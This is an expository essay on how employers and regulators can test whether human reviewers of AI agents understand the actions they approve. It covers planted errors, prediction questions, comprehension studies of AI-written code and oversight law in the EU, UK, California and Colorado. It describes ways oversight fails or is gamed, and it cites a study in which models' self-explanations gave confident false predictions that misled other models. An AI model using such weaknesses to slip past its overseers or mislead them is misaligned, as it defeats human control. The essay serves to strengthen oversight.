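Reviewers also learn what planted errors look like. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or a rare O among similar shapes. They mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. When every extra display contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the real displays, but not the other one. In an eye-tracking experiment where one letter appeared in 80% of the extra displays, students looked first at shapes resembling it and inspected no more of the display than before.

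If an employer planted only deletions, its reviewers might become good at spotting deletions while still missing leaked passwords. The measured catch rate would rise, and the employer would probably mistake this for general improvement. To avoid this, the employer would have to plant errors that cover the ways the agent actually fails, which may change with each new model.

Even airports have difficulty making planted images realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged about a third of the projected images they rated to be unrealistic. The images also become familiar. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. By the end, so many scores were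 near the top that it took twice as many images to distinguish between screeners' performance.

Planting errors also changes the work it is meant to measure. Chen and Howe added so many known targets to a simulated breast screening task that 44% of the images contained one. Compared with the usual practice of two people reading each image, participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not convincingly improve. In the first of the two experiments, they took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, up from 13.5. Becoming readier to reject actions might be an improvement for overseers who habitually approve them, but their catch rate during the test would then overstate how many errors they stop once the planting ends.

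Staff may resent planted errors if they discover them by accident. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because they thought researchers could not deceive professional radiologists, and airport screeners also know about the projected images. Telling people that planted errors exist, but not when to expect them, keeps most of the test's value. If an employer punishes misses, though, reviewers have a reason to reject anything doubtful and to warn each other about the latest planted command. The extra rejections would show up in their false alarm rate, but the warnings would make their reviewing look better than it is.

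Reviewers may also start to treat real dangers as tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional item. Partly for this reason, they want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects. An overseer who rejects a command and then learns that it was not a planted error has, if anything, more reason to worry about it.

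## Predicting, explaining and judging first

A reviewer who stops a planted error may only have recognised a suspicious word, and most of her work contains no planted errors. Her employer can also ask her about the real decisions she makes. Someone who understands an action can usually explain how it works, predict what it will do and say what they would have done themselves. These tasks are hard without that understanding, unless somebody supplies the answers.

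### Explaining how something works

In 2002 the psychologists Frank Keil and Leonid Rozenblit measured how much people overrate their understanding of everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

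People rated their understanding of how things work lower after they had tried to explain it. They overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A developer who has read only that a command "removes old build files" could easily make this mistake.

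The wording of the question matters too. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a finding by Philip Fernbach and colleagues that explaining in detail how a public policy would work undermined people's illusion that they understood it, whereas listing reasons for supporting it did not. Override boxes require reasons, so a reviewer who has to write why she approves a command may stay just as sure that she understands it. She might notice a gap in her understanding if she had to write how the command picks the files it deletes.

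But the fall in confidence is a poor measure of what somebody understands. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people explained one device and then re-rated their understanding of six. Their confidence also fell for the five devices they hadn't explained. In a second experiment, people who only copied out a description of a room also lowered their ratings, by about half as much. An employer would do better to grade the explanation than to ask the reviewer how confident she feels afterwards.

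### Teach-back

Doctors and nurses use a spoken version of this test, known as teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes the steps. The clinician gives the patient some information, then asks what the patient understood. She says she wants to make sure they are communicating well, so that the request feels less like an exam. After the patient answers, she clears up any misunderstanding and asks again, as many times as necessary.

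Reviews disagree about how well teach-back works. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found fairly consistent improvements in patients' knowledge, but less consistent effects on outcomes such as hospital readmission. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* describes a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge. Patients did become more confident in managing their health and more likely to follow advice, although the certainty of the evidence was low or very low. What clinicians call teach-back also varies, which could explain much of the disagreement.

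All of this evidence concerns whether teach-back helps patients understand, and it barely addresses whether a good reply shows that they do. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a way to check recall and, if necessary, correct it. If the nurse keeps correcting the patient and asking again until the reply is right, only the first reply is informative, as in a quiz with unlimited retakes. Even that reply may be memorised, as Flory and Emanuel suspected of quiz answers, so the nurse also has to ask about a case she hasn't covered, such as what to do after missing a dose.

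### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have turned this into a formal test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, and predicts what the system would do if the input changed.

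Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the counterfactual form. Participants saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. For example, they might see how the model answered "Do all birds fly?" and predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?" The instructions told them to predict the model's answer rather than the true one. They also rated their confidence and wrote down how they had reached each prediction. They then repeated the task with the model's explanation of its first answer, and predicted more accurately.

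A prediction test needs cases where the system goes wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who knows the subject but nothing about the system can score 95% by giving the correct answer as their prediction every time. The drivers on the test track would have correctly predicted the car's steering on an empty road. Asking them about a stationary obstacle in the lane could have identified those who wrongly expected the car to avoid it.

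Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a test around the mistakes of software that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. The software handled negation badly and classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Two hundred people studied 20 examples, half of which the software had misclassified, then predicted its classification of new sentences. Afterwards they rated how predictable they found the software.

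People's ratings of the system's predictability were almost unrelated to how well they predicted it (a correlation of 0.05). After allowing for trust and other factors, people who found it more predictable predicted somewhat better, while those with more trust in it predicted less accurately. When the researchers added random noise to the software, people's predictions became less accurate, but they felt just as able to predict it. Changing the explanation from a bar chart to a heatmap raised people's ratings without improving their predictions. Slower participants did somewhat better in this study, unlike the students who responded to drug alerts.

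### Freezing the task

A prediction question tests what someone knows about a system in general. An overseer also has to keep track of what is happening now. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter pilots, developed a test of this in the 1980s, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The simulator stops at an unpredictable moment, and the displays go blank. The pilot then answers questions at three levels: what is around them (where is the nearest aircraft?), what it means (is it a threat?) and what will happen next (where will it be in a minute?). Researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

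The obvious objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. A good pilot may not remember an altitude because she can read it off a dial. The objection matters less if the questions cover only what a person should have in mind while working.

The method suits AI agents fairly well, because an agent can pause without causing an accident. After a developer's fortieth approval of the morning, the software could hide the screen and ask her which server the agent is connected to, which folders it has changed in the past half hour and what she expects it to do next. The log would show whether her first two answers were right, and the agent's next action would show whether the third was. If she thinks the agent is on a test machine when it is on the server that holds the customer records, she has lost track of something important, even if each of her approvals looked sensible.

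### Judging before seeing the advice

Another test is to have a person record her own judgement before she sees the AI system's. Suppose a radiologist's final reports agree with an AI tool on 97 of 100 scans. She may usually reach the same conclusion on her own, or she may be copying the tool. If her earlier judgements agreed with the tool on 95 scans, she rarely changed her mind. If they agreed on only 60, she switched to the tool's answer at least 37 times, and the hospital can check whether she was right to.

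Making people decide first may also improve their decisions. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues published an influential test of "cognitive forcing", or interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. As Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* recounts, they recruited 200 people online and simulated an AI system that sometimes gave deliberately wrong suggestions. Some people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. When the suggestion was wrong, all these groups did better than people who received it with an explanation. People already inclined to think hard benefited most. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective interruptions frustrating or cumbersome.

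Later work supports the idea only in part. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that, in one-off decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the overseers an employer most wants to influence.

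Judging first could also make people stubborn. In Tetlock's experiments on accountability, people who had already taken a position tended to defend it, so a radiologist who has written "no bleeding" may be slower to accept a correct alarm. If she knows the tool's result will follow, she can also type "normal" every time. The hospital would catch this only if it compared her first judgements with what the scans turned out to show.

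A developer can record what she expects before the agent has proposed any commands for her to judge. For example, she might list the folders that the task should change. Software could then compare her list with what the agent tries to change and show her only the differences.

### Code that developers accepted

Researchers have recently begun to question developers about code that AI wrote for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main concepts.

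The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Anthropic's own post gives averages of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer most needs. Everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not, so finishing the tasks did not show understanding.

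Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, scored the lowest, at 24%, and took the longest, at 31 minutes. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the scores may reflect differences between the people rather than between the approaches.

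While that quiz tested what people had learned about a library, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked people about code they had submitted themselves. The researchers had 54 computer science students build a browser game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent built better games but scored much lower on the questions.

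The agent's users did not show this deficit only on questions about what would happen if a particular line changed. These questions displayed the relevant lines, so a capable student could work out the answer from them. But questions about what a piece of code was for also displayed the code, and the agent's users did worse on those. Half of the 12 questions tested whether students remembered code they could no longer see, whereas a reviewer normally has the code in front of her. Still, the quiz scores seem to have measured something useful, because among students whose first version worked equally well, those with higher scores were better at adding features later.

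Balepur and colleagues also recorded how students accepted the agent's edits. The average comprehension score was 62% for the six who sometimes let edits through by typing their next request, 66% for the 20 who clicked "accept all", and 78% for the seven who accepted files one by one. Accepting each file separately may therefore be modest evidence of understanding. But those seven also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they chose to work that way. If a company required everyone to accept files one by one, doing so would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

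In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) used planted errors to measure understanding. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short piece of code themselves, produced another with a chatbot and only read the description of a third. The researchers then inserted errors into all three and, without prior warning, asked the participants to find them.

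| | Their own code | Code they produced with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Share of their markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Someone who approves an agent's changes is probably closest to the last column, since she didn't write the code or work out the solution with a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the unseen code contained five errors and the others four. Participants also knew there were errors to find, and the code was short enough to check in a few minutes.

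Of the 33 people who rated their understanding, 18 gave their own code and the AI-assisted code the same score. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. Students' self-ratings in Balepur's study also tracked their quiz scores. Perhaps people judge themselves better when they have just worked with what they are rating, which Schuff's participants had not done.

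Smaller findings point in the same direction. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used it. But in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), developers who used GitHub's Copilot assistant finished their first task in half the time and scored 48% on comprehension, only slightly below the 52% they scored without it.

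AI help can also leave people knowing more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, even though nobody could use AI during the test. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. So AI having written the code is not good evidence that a developer failed to understand it, and an employer who wants to know has to ask the developer about the code.

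### Four questions about a database change

Suppose an online shop's AI agent proposes a change to the customer database and summarises it as "Removes duplicate customer records, keeping the newest for each email address. Runs as a single transaction." A single transaction means that the database carries out either the whole change or none of it.

The summary is accurate but leaves out two facts. In the shop's database, deleting a customer record also deletes the orders attached to it. And the script groups records by email address, which puts all customers without one in the same group. The reviewer can find both facts by opening the script and the database settings. Her employer asks her four questions.

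| Question | Answer from the summary alone | Answer from the script and settings |
|---|---|---|
| What does the change alter? | It deletes duplicate customer records | It also deletes every order attached to those records |
| What breaks if it fails partway? | Nothing, because the database undoes it | The same |
| Which fact would make it wrong? | Two people share an email address | That, or an older record has orders attached |
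| What happens to 300 customers who ordered by phone and gave no email address? | Nothing, because they aren't duplicates | The script keeps the newest and deletes the other 299, with their orders |

A reviewer who read only the summary answers the question about failure correctly and uses common sense to give an acceptable answer about which fact would make the change wrong. She misses the deleted orders and the phone customers. If the pass mark were two out of four, she would pass and the shop would lose the orders.

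The four questions should not count equally. Suppose 90% of reviewers who understand the change answer each question correctly. If 85% of those who read only the summary can say what happens after a failure, a correct answer to that question has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If only 5% of them correctly answer the question about phone customers, the ratio for that question is 18. These percentages are invented. An employer could find the weak questions by giving colleagues only the summary and dropping any question they can answer. Balepur and colleagues ran a similar check on their memory questions. Two students who hadn't seen the code got 38% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not reveal the answers.

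### The cost, and questions that give away the answer

At 30 seconds each, the four questions take two minutes. A developer who handles 100 prompts a day would spend three hours and 20 minutes on them, and would soon hate them. Asking about two randomly chosen decisions a day would take only four minutes, but, as with planted errors, the employer would need weeks to learn much about one developer. The employer could still ask every time a change could destroy customers' orders, when the check is well worth two minutes.

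A harder problem is that a question can prompt the reviewer to learn what it is meant to test. If she has to say what the change alters, she may open the settings for the first time and discover the orders. The shop benefits, but her answer no longer shows that she would have noticed them without the question. The employer could instead ask after she presses "approve" and before the change runs, with the script hidden. Her answers would then show what she knew when she approved it, and a wrong one could still stop the change.

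She may also get help. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings, some of them for the quiz as well. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people had stopped. An overseer already has an AI agent open, so, as with compliance quizzes, it is safer for a colleague to ask the questions in person, although that takes the colleague's time too.

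### Marking the answers when the AI knows more

An examiner who doesn't know that deleting a customer also deletes orders will mark the summary reader's answer as correct. This mistake becomes more likely as agents write changes that few people at a company could have written. The agent's own account is a poor answer key, because it may be wrong or omit the same facts as the summary. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain their own behavior. Their explanations included confident, specific predictions that were often false, and stronger AI models that relied on these explanations to predict the tested models' behavior were misled.

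Prediction questions largely avoid this problem because the examiner can run the change and check the result. The shop could apply the script to a copy of its database and count the orders before and after. Nobody has to understand the script to see that the orders of 299 phone customers are missing. A test on a copy can miss some faults, such as one that appears only when thousands of people use the site at once. And some of an AI system's work, such as a recommendation about which line of research to pursue, can't be run at all.

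Another AI model can do part of the examiner's job. In Balepur's study, people wrote templates for the questions about reasoning, and a model filled them in for each student's code. When the researchers checked the memory questions, the supposedly correct answers were in the code at least 94% of the time. This makes tailored questions practical, but it worked because the researchers could compare the answers with the code. An AI model is less reliable as a stand-in for the person taking the test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that models asked to predict a system's behavior from an explanation can get the answer without using the explanation. Their success therefore doesn't show that a human would understand the same summary.

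### Experts who cannot explain

Skilled people are often right without being able to say why. A database administrator with 20 years' experience might refuse the change because something about it bothers her, and need ten minutes to work out that the problem is the orders. A test that graded only explanations would fail her and might pass a fluent colleague who was wrong.

Tests of prediction and prior judgement are fairer to the administrator because she can answer them in few words. If she repeatedly picks out the changes that go wrong on the copy, she understands something about them, whether or not she can describe it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who held very different views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it can be trusted only where the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn it. The administrator has had that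 practice with changes that people wrote, but she may not have had it with an agent released last month, whose mistakes could be new to her.

An employer could also reasonably let her reject a change on instinct but ask for more than a feeling before she approves one. The agent can propose a wrongly rejected change again tomorrow, but the orders would be gone if she wrongly approved it.

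## What laws ask for and what a record of oversight should contain

Nobody can question reviewers about every decision, so lawmakers have had to say what counts as real human review and what an organisation must be able to show afterwards. Recent rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado all require more than clicking to approve, but they mostly require the preconditions of understanding, such as training, information, time and authority. None of them requires an organisation to measure whether its reviewers understand what they approve.

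### The EU and the UK

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

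The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring and lending from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone that date to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 mentions understanding, but it requires only that overseers be in a position to understand. The maker could point to clear instructions, a readable screen and a working stop button. The employer could add a training certificate and a job description that lets the reviewer overrule the system. All of this could be genuine even if the reviewer approved every case without reading it.

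The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second confirmation helps if the two people make different mistakes, but adds little if both confirm because they trust the software.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision with no "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated, and the person affected gets extra safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Under the same guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers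 routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output.

This goes further than the EU's wording because the reviewer must actually weigh up a recommendation, not just be able to. An employer might show that she did so with notes on individual cases, a log of the documents she consulted and examples of decisions where she overruled the system. Frequent agreement with the system doesn't prove that she approves its recommendations without considering them, and the guidance sensibly treats it as a reason to ask for more evidence.

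### California

California's new rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone, without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the tool's output means and how to use it, examine that output along with any other relevant information, and be free to make or change the decision based on what they find.

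The first condition comes closer to requiring actual understanding than any other in these four places, though it concerns the tool's output in general and not the particular decision. A training certificate would be weak evidence that a recruiter meets it, and correct predictions of how the tool would score unfamiliar applicants would be much stronger evidence. For the other two conditions, a business could offer a log of what the recruiter read and examples of outcomes she changed.

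A business that meets all three conditions is exempt from all the rules on automated decisions, including the duty to tell people about the tool in advance. This gives businesses a strong incentive to describe a recruiter who clicks through a ranked list as a reviewer. Nobody has enforced the test yet, and it is unclear how much proof the regulator will require.

### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on the same day. It gives people a right to "meaningful human review" of some decisions that go against them, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output.

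As in Europe, the employer has to give the reviewer the information but doesn't have to check that she has absorbed it. The Act also requires the reviewer not to "default to the system output". This condition concerns her judgement and is the hardest to prove.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a tool's score or ranking of a job applicant materially influenced the employer's decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. Unless the employer can rebut that presumption, it must follow the law's requirements for the tool.

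In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information besides the score, and that she had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Time is fairly easy to check. A recruiter who gets through 200 applications in a four-hour afternoon has an average of 72 seconds for each. Evidence of expertise could include the manager's experience in the job she is hiring for, which makes it more likely that she understood the applications but doesn't show that she read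 them.

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the tool. If the manager hired somebody the tool ranked fortieth, the ranking did not determine her choice. But this evidence exists only when she departs from the tool's ranking, and if the tool is good, she will often have no reason to disagree with it.

Business groups objected to an earlier version, the October draft, for a related reason. The draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds, and so "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

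When a reviewer agrees with the tool, the agreement doesn't show whether she copied it or thought for herself. The employer is in a much better position to find out than a rejected applicant. It could have her record her own decision before she sees the tool's score, then log any change she makes afterwards.

When the law does cover a tool, a rejected applicant can ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in that review under the rules. If employers comply, this prevents the system under review from drafting the justification, but an employer would have to watch the reviewer's screen to be sure she hadn't consulted a chatbot.

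The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the employer discriminated. Staney adds that the rules are adopted but not yet final. A court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, so the attorney general may not start enforcing the law against employers on 1 January.

Colorado's provisions on records contain much less about the reviewer. Organisations must keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The examples in the Colorado General Assembly's text are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, all of which describe the software. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the draft rules, Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers actually considered.

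A notice to the person affected can be just as uninformative. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required organisations to describe the role of any human reviewer. Its sample notice to a student seeking a scholarship says that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student could not tell how long the reviewer spent on her application.

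### In defence of the click

A click shows little about understanding, but it can be defended because it takes almost no time. At one second per click, a reviewer who handles 400 decisions a week spends less than seven minutes clicking. Any stronger test takes time away from the decisions themselves.

Requiring a click for each decision can also show when nobody is reviewing at all. If nothing goes ahead without a click, decisions pile up when the reviewer is missing. If her account approves 400 decisions in ten minutes, or approves any while she is on holiday, her employer can see that nobody reviewed them properly. The figures that exposed Cigna's 1.2-second denials were about as simple. A regulator can check a log of clicks in an afternoon, while interviewing every reviewer would take months.

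Finally, a click attaches a person's name to a decision. Like a signature on a contract, it can make that person answerable whether or not she read the material. People who want to appeal know whom to ask, and a manager can't claim that the computer decided. Someone who knows her name will be on the record may also take more care.

This last argument is the most important one for the click, and it depends on the named person having had a real chance to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone who lacked that chance a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 account, a human operator with only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

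One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts largely blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation partly because the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

A later crash fits her argument, although the driver was partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, repeatedly looking down before the crash, when she could have been watching the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor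 supervision of its drivers. The video didn't capture the company's failures in the months before the crash.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that create these roles and found two faults in them. First, the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, requiring a human overseer makes it easier for governments to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because the overseer appears to solve the problem.

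Before a government agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. If a pilot gave results like those of Anthropic's trial, in which people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands, the agency would have little basis for telling the public that human approval would keep them safe.

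Green's first objection is weaker than it sounds, because how well people oversee a system varies widely with the task. Airport screeners, for example, found 79% of the prohibited items in covert tests. The worst results don't show that oversight never works. But Green's remedy doesn't assume that it never works, since an agency whose reviewers do well in a pilot would pass.

### Monitoring the reviewer at work

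Reviewers who are careful during a successful pilot may not be careful a year later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that they probably won't be, because prolonged use of an AI agent weakens the skills and attention needed to oversee it. They criticize governance frameworks for describing what overseers must be able to do but saying little about whether they realistically can. Among other remedies, they propose monitoring how people review.

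One measure compares the time a reviewer takes with the complexity of what she is reviewing. If a developer spends 40 seconds each on a ten-line change and a 400-line change, she is unlikely to have read all of the longer one. This measure is better than time alone because it compares a reviewer's work on one change with her work on others. It can still mislead, since the longer change might be routine, program-generated code.

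Another measure is how often she disagrees with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if this rate falls over a long session, or as the work gets more complex, she may be deferring to it. Over months, though, a falling rate could also mean that the agent has improved. The employer could tell which is happening by planting errors of constant difficulty. If the agent has improved and she is still alert, she will reject fewer of its real proposals but catch as many planted errors as before.

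They also propose tracking whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise, arguing that a reviewer who stops asking questions "has likely stopped reviewing". This seems more promising than timing her, because she needs some idea of what might be wrong to request a particular file. But a reviewer who already knows the system well may need to ask less.

The fourth measure is planted errors, which they call "canaries". When a reviewer misses one, they suggest giving her a break, different work or more training. Planted errors don't depend on how alert the reviewer feels, so they still work when her judgement has slipped.

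*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no trial of whether these measures can identify poor reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also warn about Goodhart's law. A reviewer who knows that her employer compares the time she spends on a change with its complexity can leave long changes open while she does something else. If the employer counts requests for information, she can open an extra file on every important decision. The paper leaves how to balance these risks to further research.

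Surveillance has drawbacks even if nobody misuses the data. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but found that it was associated with slightly more stress. Workers had better attitudes towards their jobs when monitoring was open and less invasive. Most of those workers were not overseeing AI, so the results may not apply exactly, but they are a good reason for employers to collect only the data they have a use for.

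Poor reviewing may also affect the AI system itself, because developers often use people's approvals as evidence of success when they train and evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so developers train agents to write that way, which makes the agents' proposals even harder to review well. An employer that passes approvals on to a developer therefore has a further reason to check how reliable they are.

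### A record for 400 decisions a week

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend approving or refusing personal loans. A reviewer, Priya, has 30 hours a week to check 400 recommendations, or four and a half minutes each. She can accept a recommendation or send the file to a senior colleague. The bank wants a record that helps it judge how well she reviews without taking up much of her week. The record could have five parts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

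| Entry | What it can support | What it cannot show | Weekly cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of what was on screen and a list of the documents she opened | Whether she could have found a problem | Whether she noticed it | None of her time, but the bank stores more private data | The bank buries the important fact among 60 documents, or Priya opens documents without reading them |
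| Time spent on each file, used only as a floor | That she didn't read the files she closed too quickly | That she read the others | None of her time, but the bank is constantly timing her | She leaves files open |
| Five planted errors and five files known to be sound | How often she catches errors like these and how often she raises false alarms | Why she missed one, or how she does with other kinds of error | 45 minutes for Priya, 100 for the colleague who prepares the errors | Reviewers warn each other |
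| Four prediction questions | Whether she knows how the system behaves | Whether she uses that knowledge on other files | 8 minutes | She memorises answers or asks a chatbot |
| Later outcomes, plus five files that a colleague decides again | Whether her decisions were sound | Whether she or the system deserves the credit | About 23 minutes for the colleague | She sends back anything doubtful |

The copy of the screen has to include the version of the AI system and the explanation it gave, because both may change by the time somebody complains. This copy is also the bank's best protection against blaming Priya unfairly. If an applicant's second income was in a document that the software never displayed, Priya could not have known about it.

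To set the time floor, suppose each file has a 240-word summary, which takes a minute to read at four words a second, or perhaps half that to skim. If Priya closed 36 files in under 30 seconds each, the bank should treat those 36 as unreviewed unless she had seen them before. It should draw no conclusion from the time she spent on the other 364. It should not praise her for long times, or she will keep files open longer to earn the praise. The bank can also add up her times. If the total is 45 hours in a week when she worked 30, she must have had several files open at once.

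The files with planted errors could be old applications with one fact changed. In one, the system might recommend refusal because it has counted a debt twice, an error Priya could see from the bank statements. The files known to be sound are old applications that two specialists have checked. None of them belongs to an applicant waiting for an answer.

One week of these files shows very little. After 12 weeks, Priya has seen 60 planted errors and 60 sound files. Suppose she has caught 45 of the errors (75%) and wrongly sent back six of the sound files (10%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 63% to 84% for her catch rate and about 5% to 20% for her false alarm rate. That is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who approves everything, but not to rank her against a colleague who caught 70%.

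The bank can then estimate what her reviewing achieves. Suppose that 2% of the system's recommendations, or eight a week, are wrong. At a catch rate of 75%, she stops six and lets two through. At a false alarm rate of 10%, she also sends back about 39 of the 392 sound recommendations, so only about six of the 45 files she sends back each week contain a wrong recommendation. This may be worthwhile if a senior colleague can clear a file in five minutes, but not if every false alarm delays someone's loan by a fortnight.

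The same calculation can help detect gaming. Priya should be sending back about 45 of her 400 real files, or 11%. If she sends back only 3%, which is below the lower end of the range for her false-alarm rate, she may be recognising the test files and taking more care with them. But the test files might instead be unusually doubtful, so the bank would need to look at them before accusing her.

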